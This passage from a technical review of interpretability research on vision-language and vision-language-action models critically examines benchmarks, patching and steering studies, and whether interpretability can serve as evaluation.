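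The transcoders left an average of 4.9% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, and the SAEs 4.8%. These errors occur at every layer, and a low average doesn't ensure that the missing part is unimportant for a particular answer. The features were also hard to label. More than half were active for between 21 and 100 different words, and only four were active for just one. Responding to one word is too strict a standard, since a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy", but 45 features were active for all 2,413 words tested.

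Finally, Damianos and colleagues tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the pathways in 50 correct and 100 hallucinated responses. They used five measures, including how far along the sequence the pathways reached. The AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The most influential measure was this distance, which may partly reflect the length of the prompt or response.

### Explaining image and text together

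Identifying the important image patches and the important words may not show how the model combined them. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One explanation highlights the lungs and another highlights the word "cough". Both look sensible, but the model may have used only the word. Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of multimodal models.

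The first is modality influence. If removing an input changes the model's output, the explanation for that input should change too:

$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m \, \Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

Here $\Delta f_m$ is the change in the output when a neutral input replaces modality $m$, $\Delta E_m$ is the change in the explanation, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are constants.

The second is synergistic faithfulness, which means that keeping only the highlighted parts of one modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially. The third is unified stability, which means that small changes to one modality should cause only small changes in the explanations for every modality.

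Suppose a model is given a picture of a green banana beside a red apple and the question "What colour is the banana?" The question identifies the fruit and the picture shows its colour, so the answer depends on both. The model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 with both inputs, and 0.1 when either or both are missing. An explanation that highlights the banana in the picture and the word "banana" in the question could pass a test of whether keeping those parts preserves the answer and removing either changes it. But passing wouldn't show that the word led the model to that part of the picture.

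The requirement can't separate this case from one in which the inputs make independent contributions. An X-ray model might give pneumonia a probability of 0.9 with both inputs, 0.5 with either one and 0.1 with neither. Removing one input lowers the probability here too. The difference appears only when the researcher also removes both:

$$I = f_{\text{both}} - f_{\text{image}} - f_{\text{text}} + f_{\text{neither}}$$

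This interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the banana and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0 for the X-ray. Agarwal's tests change one modality at a time, so they don't include this comparison.

The first requirement is too weak as written. Agarwal intends it to expose a model that ignores the X-ray, because the explanation should then show that the X-ray has no influence. But if $\Delta f_m$ is zero, the inequality holds however much the explanation changes. Since a probability can change by at most 1, setting $\beta_m$ equal to $\alpha_m$ also makes every explanation pass. The requirement can reject an explanation only if someone fixes the constants beforehand.

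A stability rule requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. If a picture has a banana on one side and an apple on the other, changing "banana" to "apple" in the text should move a good explanation to the other side of the picture. The rule would therefore have to treat this one-token change as large. Checking whether the explanation moves would directly test whether it captures the link between word and image.

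Few researchers had adopted such tests by August 2025. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reviews 52 studies of multimodal explanations, of which only eight used any measure of quality other than faithfulness. Newer methods at least explain the inputs jointly. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) fits one simple model to a VLM's responses to altered inputs and uses it to estimate how much each modality and its parts contribute. This method treats the VLM as a black box, so the result describes the VLM's behaviour rather than its mechanism. Agarwal also argued that circuit methods did not yet transfer to multimodal models, but work on Gemma and other VLMs has since made that claim partly out of date.

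### Scoring the methods themselves

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to help researchers choose between methods that find different circuits in the same model. It uses four text tasks: arithmetic, science questions, simple multiple choice and completing sentences with the right name. Each input comes with fixed contrasting inputs, because changing the contrast changes the task. For example, if the contrast replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to a random name.

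The first of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits. Each method must produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark measures the faithfulness $F$ of each circuit, then combines the results into two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. The first score, CPR, rewards circuits that perform the task well, and higher is better. The second, CMD, penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, and zero is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size, because they left out components that hurt performance, CPR would be about 1.2 and CMD about 0.2. At 0.8, CPR would fall to 0.8 but CMD would stay at 0.2.

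Both scores are meant to reward methods that reach high faithfulness with small circuits. But circuits with more than 20% of the connections account for 80% of the range of $k$, so performance at the smallest sizes has little effect on either score.

The second track scores methods for finding a particular variable inside a hidden state. Each method identifies candidate features for the variable, and the benchmark tests whether changing them alters the output as changing the variable should. The best method learned the features from labelled examples. SAE features were no better than the ordinary entries of the hidden state, which is a reason for caution about SAEs in VLMs too. The result doesn't cover transcoders used to trace pathways.

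Most of these scores measure how closely a result matches the model's behaviour rather than a known mechanism. For one task, however, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a circuit they had specified, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, three teams improved on earlier methods for finding circuits and one on earlier methods for finding variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

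### Is there a multimodal benchmark with known mechanisms?

No multimodal benchmark appears to have a known internal circuit yet. The closest is the one Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues introduced in *GridVQA-X* (June 2026). They trained two copies of MDETR, a model that links phrases to objects in pictures, on questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. One copy had to use the squares' positions because its training pictures also contained red squares that were not left of the circle, while the other could count every red square because all of them were left of it.

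The shortcut model scored 100% on pictures like those it had trained on but 49% on the other copy's pictures. It scored 8% on questions that combined two spatial relations with colours and shapes, but still scored 100% on questions without spatial relations. These results are good evidence that the model ignored position.

Belsare and colleagues then tested whether existing explanation methods could tell the two models apart, and they generally could not. MultiViz placed about 44% of its weight on the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP placed 69% there for the shortcut model and 62% for the model that used positions. Some of this similarity is expected, because a model that counts all the red squares does depend on them. Highlighting them is therefore correct for both models when each receives its own kind of picture.

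The benchmark's standard for a correct explanation is also open to question. Belsare and colleagues say that changing any object other than the targets and reference objects can't affect the right answer, so an explanation that highlights such an object must be wrong. But if a green square to the left of the blue circle turns red, the count goes up. A model that counts properly has to check that square, so an explanation that gives it some weight may be correct.

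GridVQA-X tests methods that highlight parts of the input, not methods that find circuits. It provides ground truth about which information each model needs to answer correctly, but not about which heads and MLPs process it. A closer counterpart to MIB would require a small VLM trained to use a specified circuit, and matched images for patching. Researchers could then test whether patching with noise, blank images or edited pairs identifies the right components.

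## Do the findings hold for larger models, robots and other modalities?

Most experiments on the internals of multimodal models use open VLMs with 2 to 13 billion parameters, which give short answers to questions about one image. Lin and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2025 and divided the models into three families. All three work with images and text, and none covers audio or robots.

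A result from such a VLM may not hold for a larger model, a different architecture or a different task, and each needs its own evidence. For example, colour information might be in the same place in a bigger version of LLaVA but not in a model of the same size that learned from images and text together.

### Larger models

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists open multimodal models with up to a trillion parameters. The largest, Kimi K2.5, uses about 32 billion parameters per token, because a router sends each token through only some of its MLPs. This makes patching harder to interpret, since a hidden state patched in from another run may also change which MLPs the router selects.

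The blue-banana study, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, found the decisive colour information at the image positions in its largest models as well as in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But when a passage contradicted a model's stored knowledge about something in a picture, Gemma-3-12B usually answered from that knowledge and Gemma-3-27B almost never did. Where a model holds information may therefore vary less with size than how it resolves a conflict, but that is a guess from a handful of models.

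### Models that learn images and text together

An and colleagues distinguish three designs for multimodal models. In late fusion, developers attach an encoder to an already trained language model, as in LLaVA. In mid-fusion, separate encoders feed a backbone trained on several kinds of input, as in Qwen2.5-VL. In early fusion, a single transformer processes every input as tokens, as in Chameleon. Late and mid-fusion are hard to tell apart in practice because both have encoders, a connecting module and a decoder.

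Early fusion can change the route image information takes. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares Chameleon and Emu3, which learned from images and text from the start and can generate both, with four models built on existing language models. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image. The researchers stopped the text from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens before it. The table gives accuracy on VQA v2 and a standard caption-quality score.

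| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, VQA v2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, VQA v2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, VQA v2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking one marker did more damage than blocking all the image tokens. The researchers say the same of Emu3, but on VQA v2 blocking the image tokens did more damage. LLaVA's score of zero on VQA v2 with its image tokens blocked is suspicious, because many of the questions have yes/no answers and a model that merely lacked the picture should get some right. Blocking the tokens probably disrupted its output altogether.

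Patching gave cleaner results. Serra and colleagues replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal. This changed which of the two animals the model favoured in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA. Attention would have been a poor guide to how image information reaches the text. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the picture but carried almost no information about what the picture showed.

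Chameleon and Emu3 differ from the other models in several ways, so the cause of the bottleneck is unclear. Image generation alone does not explain it, because two of the four models without the bottleneck also generate images. The researchers suspect a combination of image generation, training from scratch and image tokens that record low-level detail. They also removed the dependence on the marker by hiding it during fine-tuning, and when nothing was blocked, scores stayed roughly the same. A benchmark would therefore not show that only the original depends on a single token.

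Chameleon and Emu3 use a separate component to turn images into tokens, but some newer models, such as Gemma-4-12B, pass barely processed image patches straight to the language model. The title of *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) indicates that layers inside such a model can do what a separate encoder would do.

When a model has no encoder, researchers have no encoder output to compare with the decoder's answer. A failed probe on the incoming patches is not evidence about perception, because the model has not yet processed the picture. Researchers have to find the layers where a property becomes readable and test whether later layers use it. Some explanations also rely on components that these models lack. Shanbhag and colleagues, for example, limit their account of the late use of images to models with an encoder and an adapter.

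### What a robot does with an instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Many VLAs consist of a VLM and a smaller module, the action expert, which produces the movements. In a common design, the expert starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a short sequence of movements. This output has no answer token, so researchers need a measure other than the logit difference.

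In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used the expert's training error:

$$\lVert v_\theta - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the noise, $x_1$ is the movement recorded in a demonstration, and $v_\theta$ is the change that the expert predicts. They studied two VLAs, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark. They changed the instruction in five ways:

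- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They then estimated each layer's contribution with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Reversing a direction appeared to have the largest effect in the early layers of both action experts, especially layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym.

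Exact patching on some of the layers confirmed the estimates for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95, but not for π0.5, where the correlation was 0.09. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about the sign of the effect. The signs are also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula and its discussion conflict. By the formula, a negative value means that restoring the original instruction's states reduced the error, as it should if the model uses the instruction, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat negative values in the late layers as an oddity.

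The measure also can't distinguish understanding from confusion. Suppose the demonstration shows the robot putting a mug on the left plate, and the researchers change the instruction to "right". The error rises whether the model correctly moves towards the right plate or moves somewhere useless, because both movements depart from the demonstration. The researchers acknowledge that their results show only that language influences the movement. They didn't run a real or simulated robot, so their study can't show whether the internal effects match what a robot does.

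Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did let VLAs act, mostly in simulation. The table shows how often four VLAs completed LIBERO tasks with the right instruction and without one. In the object tasks, the scene largely reveals what to do, while in the goal tasks it allows several possibilities.

| Model | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0%, 31.6% | 92.6%, 5.8% |
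| OpenVLA-OFT | 100%, 96.0% | 98.0%, 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100%, 60.0% | 94.0%, 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0%, 70.0% | 97.0%, 0.0% |

The models evidently relied on the instruction more when the scene was ambiguous. A fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero even on the object tasks. A model can also rely on an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of every model, so they did not reveal these differences.

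These results partly match Wulff and Cangelosi's. Both studies found that deleting the instruction affects performance. But on LIBERO's long tasks, which Wulff and Cangelosi also used, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 83% of the time with the right instruction, 67% with none and 47% when the instruction named the wrong object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had seemed to do almost no harm. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of GR00T and may have chosen the wrong objects differently.

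### Objects or locations?

Grant and colleagues also argue that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than to objects. They recorded the action expert's hidden states during one task and used them to replace its states during another. By their measure, the robot running π0.5 then followed the first task's path 99.6% of the time.

However, they overwrote every action position at layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer expert. By then the expert has almost finished computing the movement, so the robot should repeat the recorded movement whether the policy tracks objects or coordinates. The same problem affects their test on a real arm, where they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials when they inserted the recorded states, but it went to the new position when they didn't, which suggests that this policy did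 track the object.

A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internals, supports the claim about coordinates better. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, moved the target objects in LIBERO to places where they had not been during training. All four VLAs failed every time. The gripper went to the old location and picked up whatever was there. The real arm's success suggests that this behaviour depends on the training data and isn't inherent in VLAs.

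### Steering robots

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for MLP neurons that push the output towards words such as "fast" or "slow", then fixed their activity at a high value. In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, while "high" neurons made little difference. In the real-arm speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers compared these with what the steered model would have done. They report changes in motion but no task success rates, so a slower robot may also have succeeded less often.

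Li did measure success. The tasks combined parts of two familiar ones. For instance, π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, and now had to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. For each familiar task, Li averaged the hidden states at the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations. Li then shifted the states from one task's average towards the other's as the robot worked:

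$$h \leftarrow h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The robot first gets a push towards the first task, gets none at the halfway point, and then gets a push towards the second task.

Success on 20 such tasks rose from 9% to 83%. But switching π0's instruction from the first task to the second halfway through raised it to 69%, so most of the gain didn't require changing the hidden states. Both methods depend on a person to choose the two tasks and the timing, so neither shows that π0 could have combined the skills by itself. In some tasks, Li exploited π0's tendency to go to locations learned in training. To make π0 pick up orange juice, Li put the juice where a wine bottle had been in training and used the hidden states for the wine bottle.

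Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered the action expert instead. They compared hidden states from successful and failed attempts and built a filter from each set:

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

where $R$ records how much the states vary in each direction and $a$ controls how selective the filter is. A direction with variance $\lambda$ keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$ of its size, so with $a = 1$ a variance of 9 keeps 90% and a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. They combined the filters to favour directions typical of success but not of failure. After fitting on 15 attempts per task, they tested the method on new ones. Average success rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on three real tasks.

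The gains on two of the three simulated benchmarks came from partly trained models, because fully trained ones rarely failed. Miao and colleagues infer that VLAs contain useful knowledge that the action expert does not use. The results fit this explanation, but the method also received new information about each task from the labelled successes and failures.

### Combining text, pictures and sound

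*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a third kind of input helps a model reason. The researchers wrote simple puzzles in which a fact, such as "Bob is curious", and a rule, such as "Curious people are purple", lead to a conclusion. The rules were always in text. Each fact could appear as a sentence, synthetic speech or a small diagram, so the researchers controlled which input held which fact. They gave four open models (5.6 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 four-option questions in each condition.

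The table gives average accuracy with the facts spread over all three inputs, and with the facts in one kind of input only.

| Role of the facts | Spread over all three | Diagrams only | Speech only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, repeated | 91% | 81% | 80% | 96% |
| Different facts, each sufficient | 99% | 86% | 84% | 97% |
| One useful fact among distractors | 70% | 65% | 75% | 94% |
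| Three facts, all necessary | 52% | 73% | 82% | 95% |

Extra inputs helped most when each gave the model another independent way to reach the answer. Repeating a fact helped compared with a diagram or speech alone, but compared with text alone, it lowered accuracy by more than 11 points in two models and barely changed it in the other two.

Accuracy dropped most when models had to combine a fact from each input, falling below their accuracy on any single input. If the only problem were that models read diagrams and speech less well than text, accuracy should have fallen between the best and worst single inputs. The drop was large in three models but small in Phi-4, which scored 79.1% with the facts spread across inputs and 80.0% with diagrams alone.

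Wang and colleagues also report losses of 7 to 13 points when they split a chain of reasoning across inputs. This comparison is less informative because the single-input version contained only the last fact in the chain, which was enough to answer the question. The extra facts may have distracted the models, so putting the whole chain in text would have been a fairer baseline. When the inputs supported different answers, two models preferred text, one diagrams and one speech, although all four reasoned best from text.

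The internal analysis adds less than the controlled design. A probe using attention patterns identified with perfect accuracy whether a fact came from text, speech or a diagram. This is unsurprising, since the three differ in form and token count, and it doesn't show that the difference biases the answer. Another probe only partly distinguished useful facts from distractors.

The researchers also intervened on attention by dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. A token that scores 2 higher than another normally gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight, but with $\tau = 1.8$ it gets only $e^{2/1.8} \approx 3.0$ times. Flattening attention this way in the first four layers improved Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy, while doing so in later layers had little effect. This is causal evidence that attention in the early layers affects accuracy, but it doesn't isolate a bias between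 kinds of input, because the change also flattens attention among tokens of the same kind.

The most useful remedy needed no access to the models' internals. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy substantially by asking the models to list the facts first and reason about them in a second step. They conclude that the models struggle to recognise and reason in one pass. But listing the facts turns them into text, the models' strongest input, which could also explain the improvement.

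### Models that reason before they answer

Many experiments track the logit of the first answer token. In a model that writes several paragraphs first, that token may be "Let" or "The". Measuring the final answer instead creates a different problem, because by then the model can read the answer from its own text. If $V$ is the picture, $R$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer, then

$$p(A \mid V) = \sum_R p(R \mid V)\, p(A \mid R, V)$$

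Suppose a model writes "the banana is green" in 90% of runs with a green banana and 10% of runs with a yellow one, and always answers with the colour it wrote. If a researcher keeps the reasoning fixed and swaps the green banana for a yellow one just before the answer, the answer stays the same, so the picture seems to have no effect. If the model writes its reasoning again after the swap, the share of "green" answers falls by 80 percentage points. The picture affects the answer by changing which reasoning the model is likely to write, $p(R \mid V)$, and the first test misses this because it keeps the reasoning fixed.

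Rewriting the reasoning is the better test of whether the answer depends on the picture, but it takes a lot of compute. One changed word can change the rest of the text, so researchers can't compare two runs token by token and need many runs per picture to separate the effect from chance. To find where the dependence arises, they can patch at the point where the model first writes the colour. Robots raise the same difficulty, since each movement changes the camera's next image.

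An early token is sometimes worth studying because it determines whether the model reasons at all. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports steering a navigation model at its first token so that it reasoned before moving. In over 40 real-world trials, the success rate was 37.2% without steering and 74.4% with it. However, the unsteered model always went first, and an operator applied steering only after seeing it fail. The steered result therefore benefits from a second attempt, which a fair comparison would also have given the unsteered model.

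### Tests for closed models

Developers can run internal tests on their own closed models, but outsiders usually can't. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, included GPT-4o when they compared recall from names and from pictures, but they couldn't patch its hidden states. Outside evaluators can still remove the image and use several of the controlled designs.

| Question | Test that needs only outputs | What internal access could add |
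|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the right part of the picture? | Edit that part and leave the rest alone | Which tokens and layers carry the information |
| Did the model fail to recognise something or to recall a fact about it? | Ask for its name, then put the name in the question | Whether recognition came too late for recall |
| Can the model combine different inputs? | Move the same facts between text, pictures and speech | Where in the network the combination fails |
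| Does a robot follow its instruction? | Delete or change the instruction, or move the object | Whether the instruction reached the action expert |

If an API returns token probabilities, evaluators can also track small shifts between two answers. If the provider shows the full written reasoning of a model that reasons at length, they can compare that reasoning across edited pictures. Internal tests would require the provider to run the evaluators' code or grant access to the hidden states. Evaluators could instead study an open model from the same developer, but they would first need to check that both models respond alike to the same edits. Even then, the contrast between the two sizes of Gemma 3 is a reason not to assume that the open and closed models share a mechanism.

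## Can interpretability count as evaluation, and what does multimodal work add to it?

Interpretability can count as evaluation when its claims are falsifiable, other researchers can reproduce them, and they predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Few current methods meet all three standards. Multimodal work makes the standards easier to apply because a researcher can remove or contradict the image without changing the question.

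### Repair, detection and prediction

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a trustworthy account of a model's internals would let an evaluator repair a known failure at its source, detect a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer, and predict failures that nobody has observed. Repair needs falsifiable claims, detection needs reproducible ones, and prediction needs claims that extend to new inputs. Unlike an attention map that merely looks sensible, the claim "these heads carry the banana's colour" is falsifiable, because a researcher can patch the heads, and an unchanged answer would count against the claim.

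One of their examples of successful repair is a model that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays (Koh et al., 2020). It is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as bone spurs, and then computes its answer from them. The model's performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had predicted. But the developers had to choose and label those concepts before training, and the VLMs in most mechanistic experiments have no layer of predefined concepts to correct.

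For ordinary models, Lee and colleagues' own evidence is mostly discouraging. Steering with SAE features works on some inputs and fails or has side effects on others. The features also depend on the SAE's training data. One feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not generalise to web text. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. The table gives the researchers' ratings of four families of methods.

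| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out activation patching and circuit analysis, which supply much of the causal evidence about VLMs. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, but reproducibility establishes little by itself, because a probe that detects leaves instead of green bananas will do so every time.

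Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron controls the choice of "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor" or "male", and both readings would fit the data equally well. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two readings.

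The researchers accept that reproducibility can't settle such cases and that only different predictions for new inputs can. Their argument therefore depends mostly on prediction, the part with the least evidence. They propose looking for overlap between a model's directions for gender and profession, then writing sentences that separate gender from profession, but they haven't tried this. Neighbourhood invariance, a measure they cite, has predicted performance on unfamiliar data where other methods failed. It requires only a choice of transformations to apply to the data, which makes it close to a behavioural test.

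Lee and colleagues also discuss a text-only precedent for benchmarks that models can answer without the picture. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and models could often do this after reading only one of the two. But Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) showed that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on that shortcut. Similarly, a VLM that can answer a question without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to look inside the model, though an evaluator could also edit one sentence and record whether the answer changes.

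### A pass/fail test of mechanism

Habibi and colleagues turned a claim about mechanism into a score in the text-only experiment, where one small model learned to write database queries using the schema and another, without it, had to memorise likely names. A typical request is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", and the correct query selects the column "website" from the table "backup". Neither name appears in the request, so the model has to read them in the schema or guess them from similar requests in training.

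The three conditions of their test start from how far the model's preference moves when one word of the schema changes:

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i^{\text{original}}) - d(x_i^{\text{changed}})$$

Here $d$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the alternative. Restoring the word's original hidden state at layer $L$ recovers a share $r_i(L)$ of that gap. A pair of prompts passes if

$$|\Delta_i| \geq 0.4, \qquad \max_L r_i(L) \geq 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_i(L^*) \geq 0.9$$

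where $L^*$ is the layer that most often reached 90% recovery across all pairs. If $d$ falls from 2.0 to −1.0 when the word changes, the gap is 3.0. A patch that brings $d$ back up to 1.8 recovers 2.8 of it, or 93%.

The condition on $\max_L r_i(L)$ is weak because the two prompts differ only at the replaced word. Patching that word before the first layer would turn one prompt into the other and recover 100% of the gap, whatever mechanism the model uses. Recovery may stay high for another layer or two, and layers 0 to 2 did account for 89% of the pairs that the schema-trained model passed. The test may therefore depend mostly on whether the changed word moves the logits by 0.4, which anyone with access to the model's token probabilities could measure without patching. The rule also ignores the sign of $\Delta_i$, so it counts shifts towards the wrong name.

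The comparison also puts the memorising model at a disadvantage. Every test prompt contained a schema, and that model had never seen one in training. Adding a schema to its prompts cut its share of fully correct queries from 72.1% to 10.4%. Some of the difference in pass rates (76% for the schema-trained model and 59% for the memorising one) may therefore come from the unfamiliar format.

The table breaks the pass rates down by type of replacement, with 20 pairs in each row.

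| Words swapped in the schema | Schema-trained model | Memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, both column names in training ("price", "cost") | 55% | 25% |
| Synonyms, neither a column name ("mouse", "rat") | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both column names ("price", "brand") | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated, neither a column name ("mouse", "car") | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, one a column name and one not ("price", "rat") | 75% | 70% |

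The schema-trained model passed 17 more pairs than the memorising one, and synonym pairs accounted for 13 of the 17. Both models reacted when an unrelated word appeared, so that reaction is little evidence of whether a model uses the schema properly. Synonym pairs require a model to track the exact word and not just its meaning. The smallest contrasts therefore separated the two models best.

Habibi and colleagues say the memorising model lacks the intended algorithm, but they set no pass mark for a model as a whole. Even the schema-trained model failed 24 of the 100 pairs.

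### What a visual version would need

An evaluator could build a similar test for "What colour is the banana?" by changing only the fruit's colour in the picture instead of replacing a word. The rule should keep the sign of $\Delta_i$, so that a model passes only if its preference moves towards the colour in the picture.

The test also needs an edit that should have no effect. If the evaluator recolours the leaves and leaves the banana alone, the preference should hardly move:

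$$\Delta_i^{\text{banana}} \geq \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Delta_i^{\text{leaves}}| < \tau'$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are thresholds. A model that reads the banana's colour from the leaves would fail both conditions. One that mixes the two sources might pass the first and fail the second. The database test had no control of this kind.

A condition on patching must be one that a model can fail. Copying all the image tokens at the decoder's input recovers everything by construction, as does copying the schema word before the first layer. The evaluator could instead choose a few heads or image tokens using one set of pictures, then test them on another set against random choices of the same size. Choosing only tokens over the banana would risk missing colour information, which the encoder also spreads to other tokens.

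The thresholds need calibration too, because a shift of 0.4 may be large in one model and small in another. One way to calibrate them is to train two copies of a small VLM, one on pictures where the leaves reveal the banana's colour and one on pictures where they don't. GridVQA-X used a similar design for spatial position. A good threshold would separate the two copies.

Finally, the internal score has to add information that the model's answers don't already provide. The edited pictures give a behavioural score, the share of pairs where both answers are right. The mechanistic test would be worth running if it predicted which models, among those with equal behavioural scores, would fail on new kinds of picture.

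### Deciding what the right mechanism is

Researchers can use an internal test to grade a model only if they have decided what the model should be doing, which isn't always obvious. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe an example from robotics in *Position*. Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared trained walking controllers with a simple oscillator that ignores the robot's sensors. The oscillator was competitive on standard benchmarks, and it kept working when the sensors became noisy, while the trained controllers got much worse. A test that required good controllers to use their sensors would have given the oscillator a lower grade, even though it was more robust.

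The language prior raises the same difficulty, since it is sometimes right to rely on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a banana is green after seeing a picture are

$$\frac{p(\text{green} \mid \text{picture})}{p(\text{yellow} \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{p(\text{green})}{p(\text{yellow})} \times \frac{p(\text{picture} \mid \text{green})}{p(\text{picture} \mid \text{yellow})}$$

Suppose that 1% of bananas are green, the rest are yellow, and a dark photograph is 10 times as likely to come from a green banana as from a yellow one. The odds of green are then 10 to 99, a chance of only 9%, so "yellow" is the better answer. If the photograph is clear and 10,000 times as likely to come from a green banana, the chance of green is 99%. A prior that influences the answer is therefore a fault only when it outweighs clear evidence, so brightly recoloured fruit makes a better test than a dark photograph.

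*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) connects this problem to the older theory of psychological testing. Grounding, like intelligence, is a construct, which evaluators can't observe directly and must infer from test results. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and it may be valid for one population but not another. Burden's example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. An internal test can fail in the same way. Patching image tokens might be a good way to measure grounding in LLaVA but underrate it in Chameleon, where much of the information about the picture reaches the text through a single marker token.

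Burden also argues that evaluation is for predicting, so evaluators should care most about whether a score predicts how a system will perform elsewhere. By that criterion, high circuit faithfulness or probe accuracy is worth little until someone shows that it predicts errors.

Sometimes the mechanism matters for its own sake. Lee and colleagues mention regulations that forbid the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions. Under such rules, a bank that used a VLM to assess loan applications might have to show that the model ignored the applicant's skin colour in a photograph, even if its decisions were accurate and looked reasonable.

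### The argument for putting behaviour first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that studying internals is the wrong place to start. They mainly criticize research that looks inside language models for beliefs, desires and intentions. Such research is a form of propositional interpretability, the term Chalmers (2025) uses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* for explaining an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that it is hot outside.

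Researchers in this area often start from a list of features that beliefs should have. On one such list, beliefs are mostly true, fit together, occur across many topics and guide behaviour. The researchers then train a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". If the probe succeeds and the internal state it detects has the other features, they conclude that the model has beliefs.

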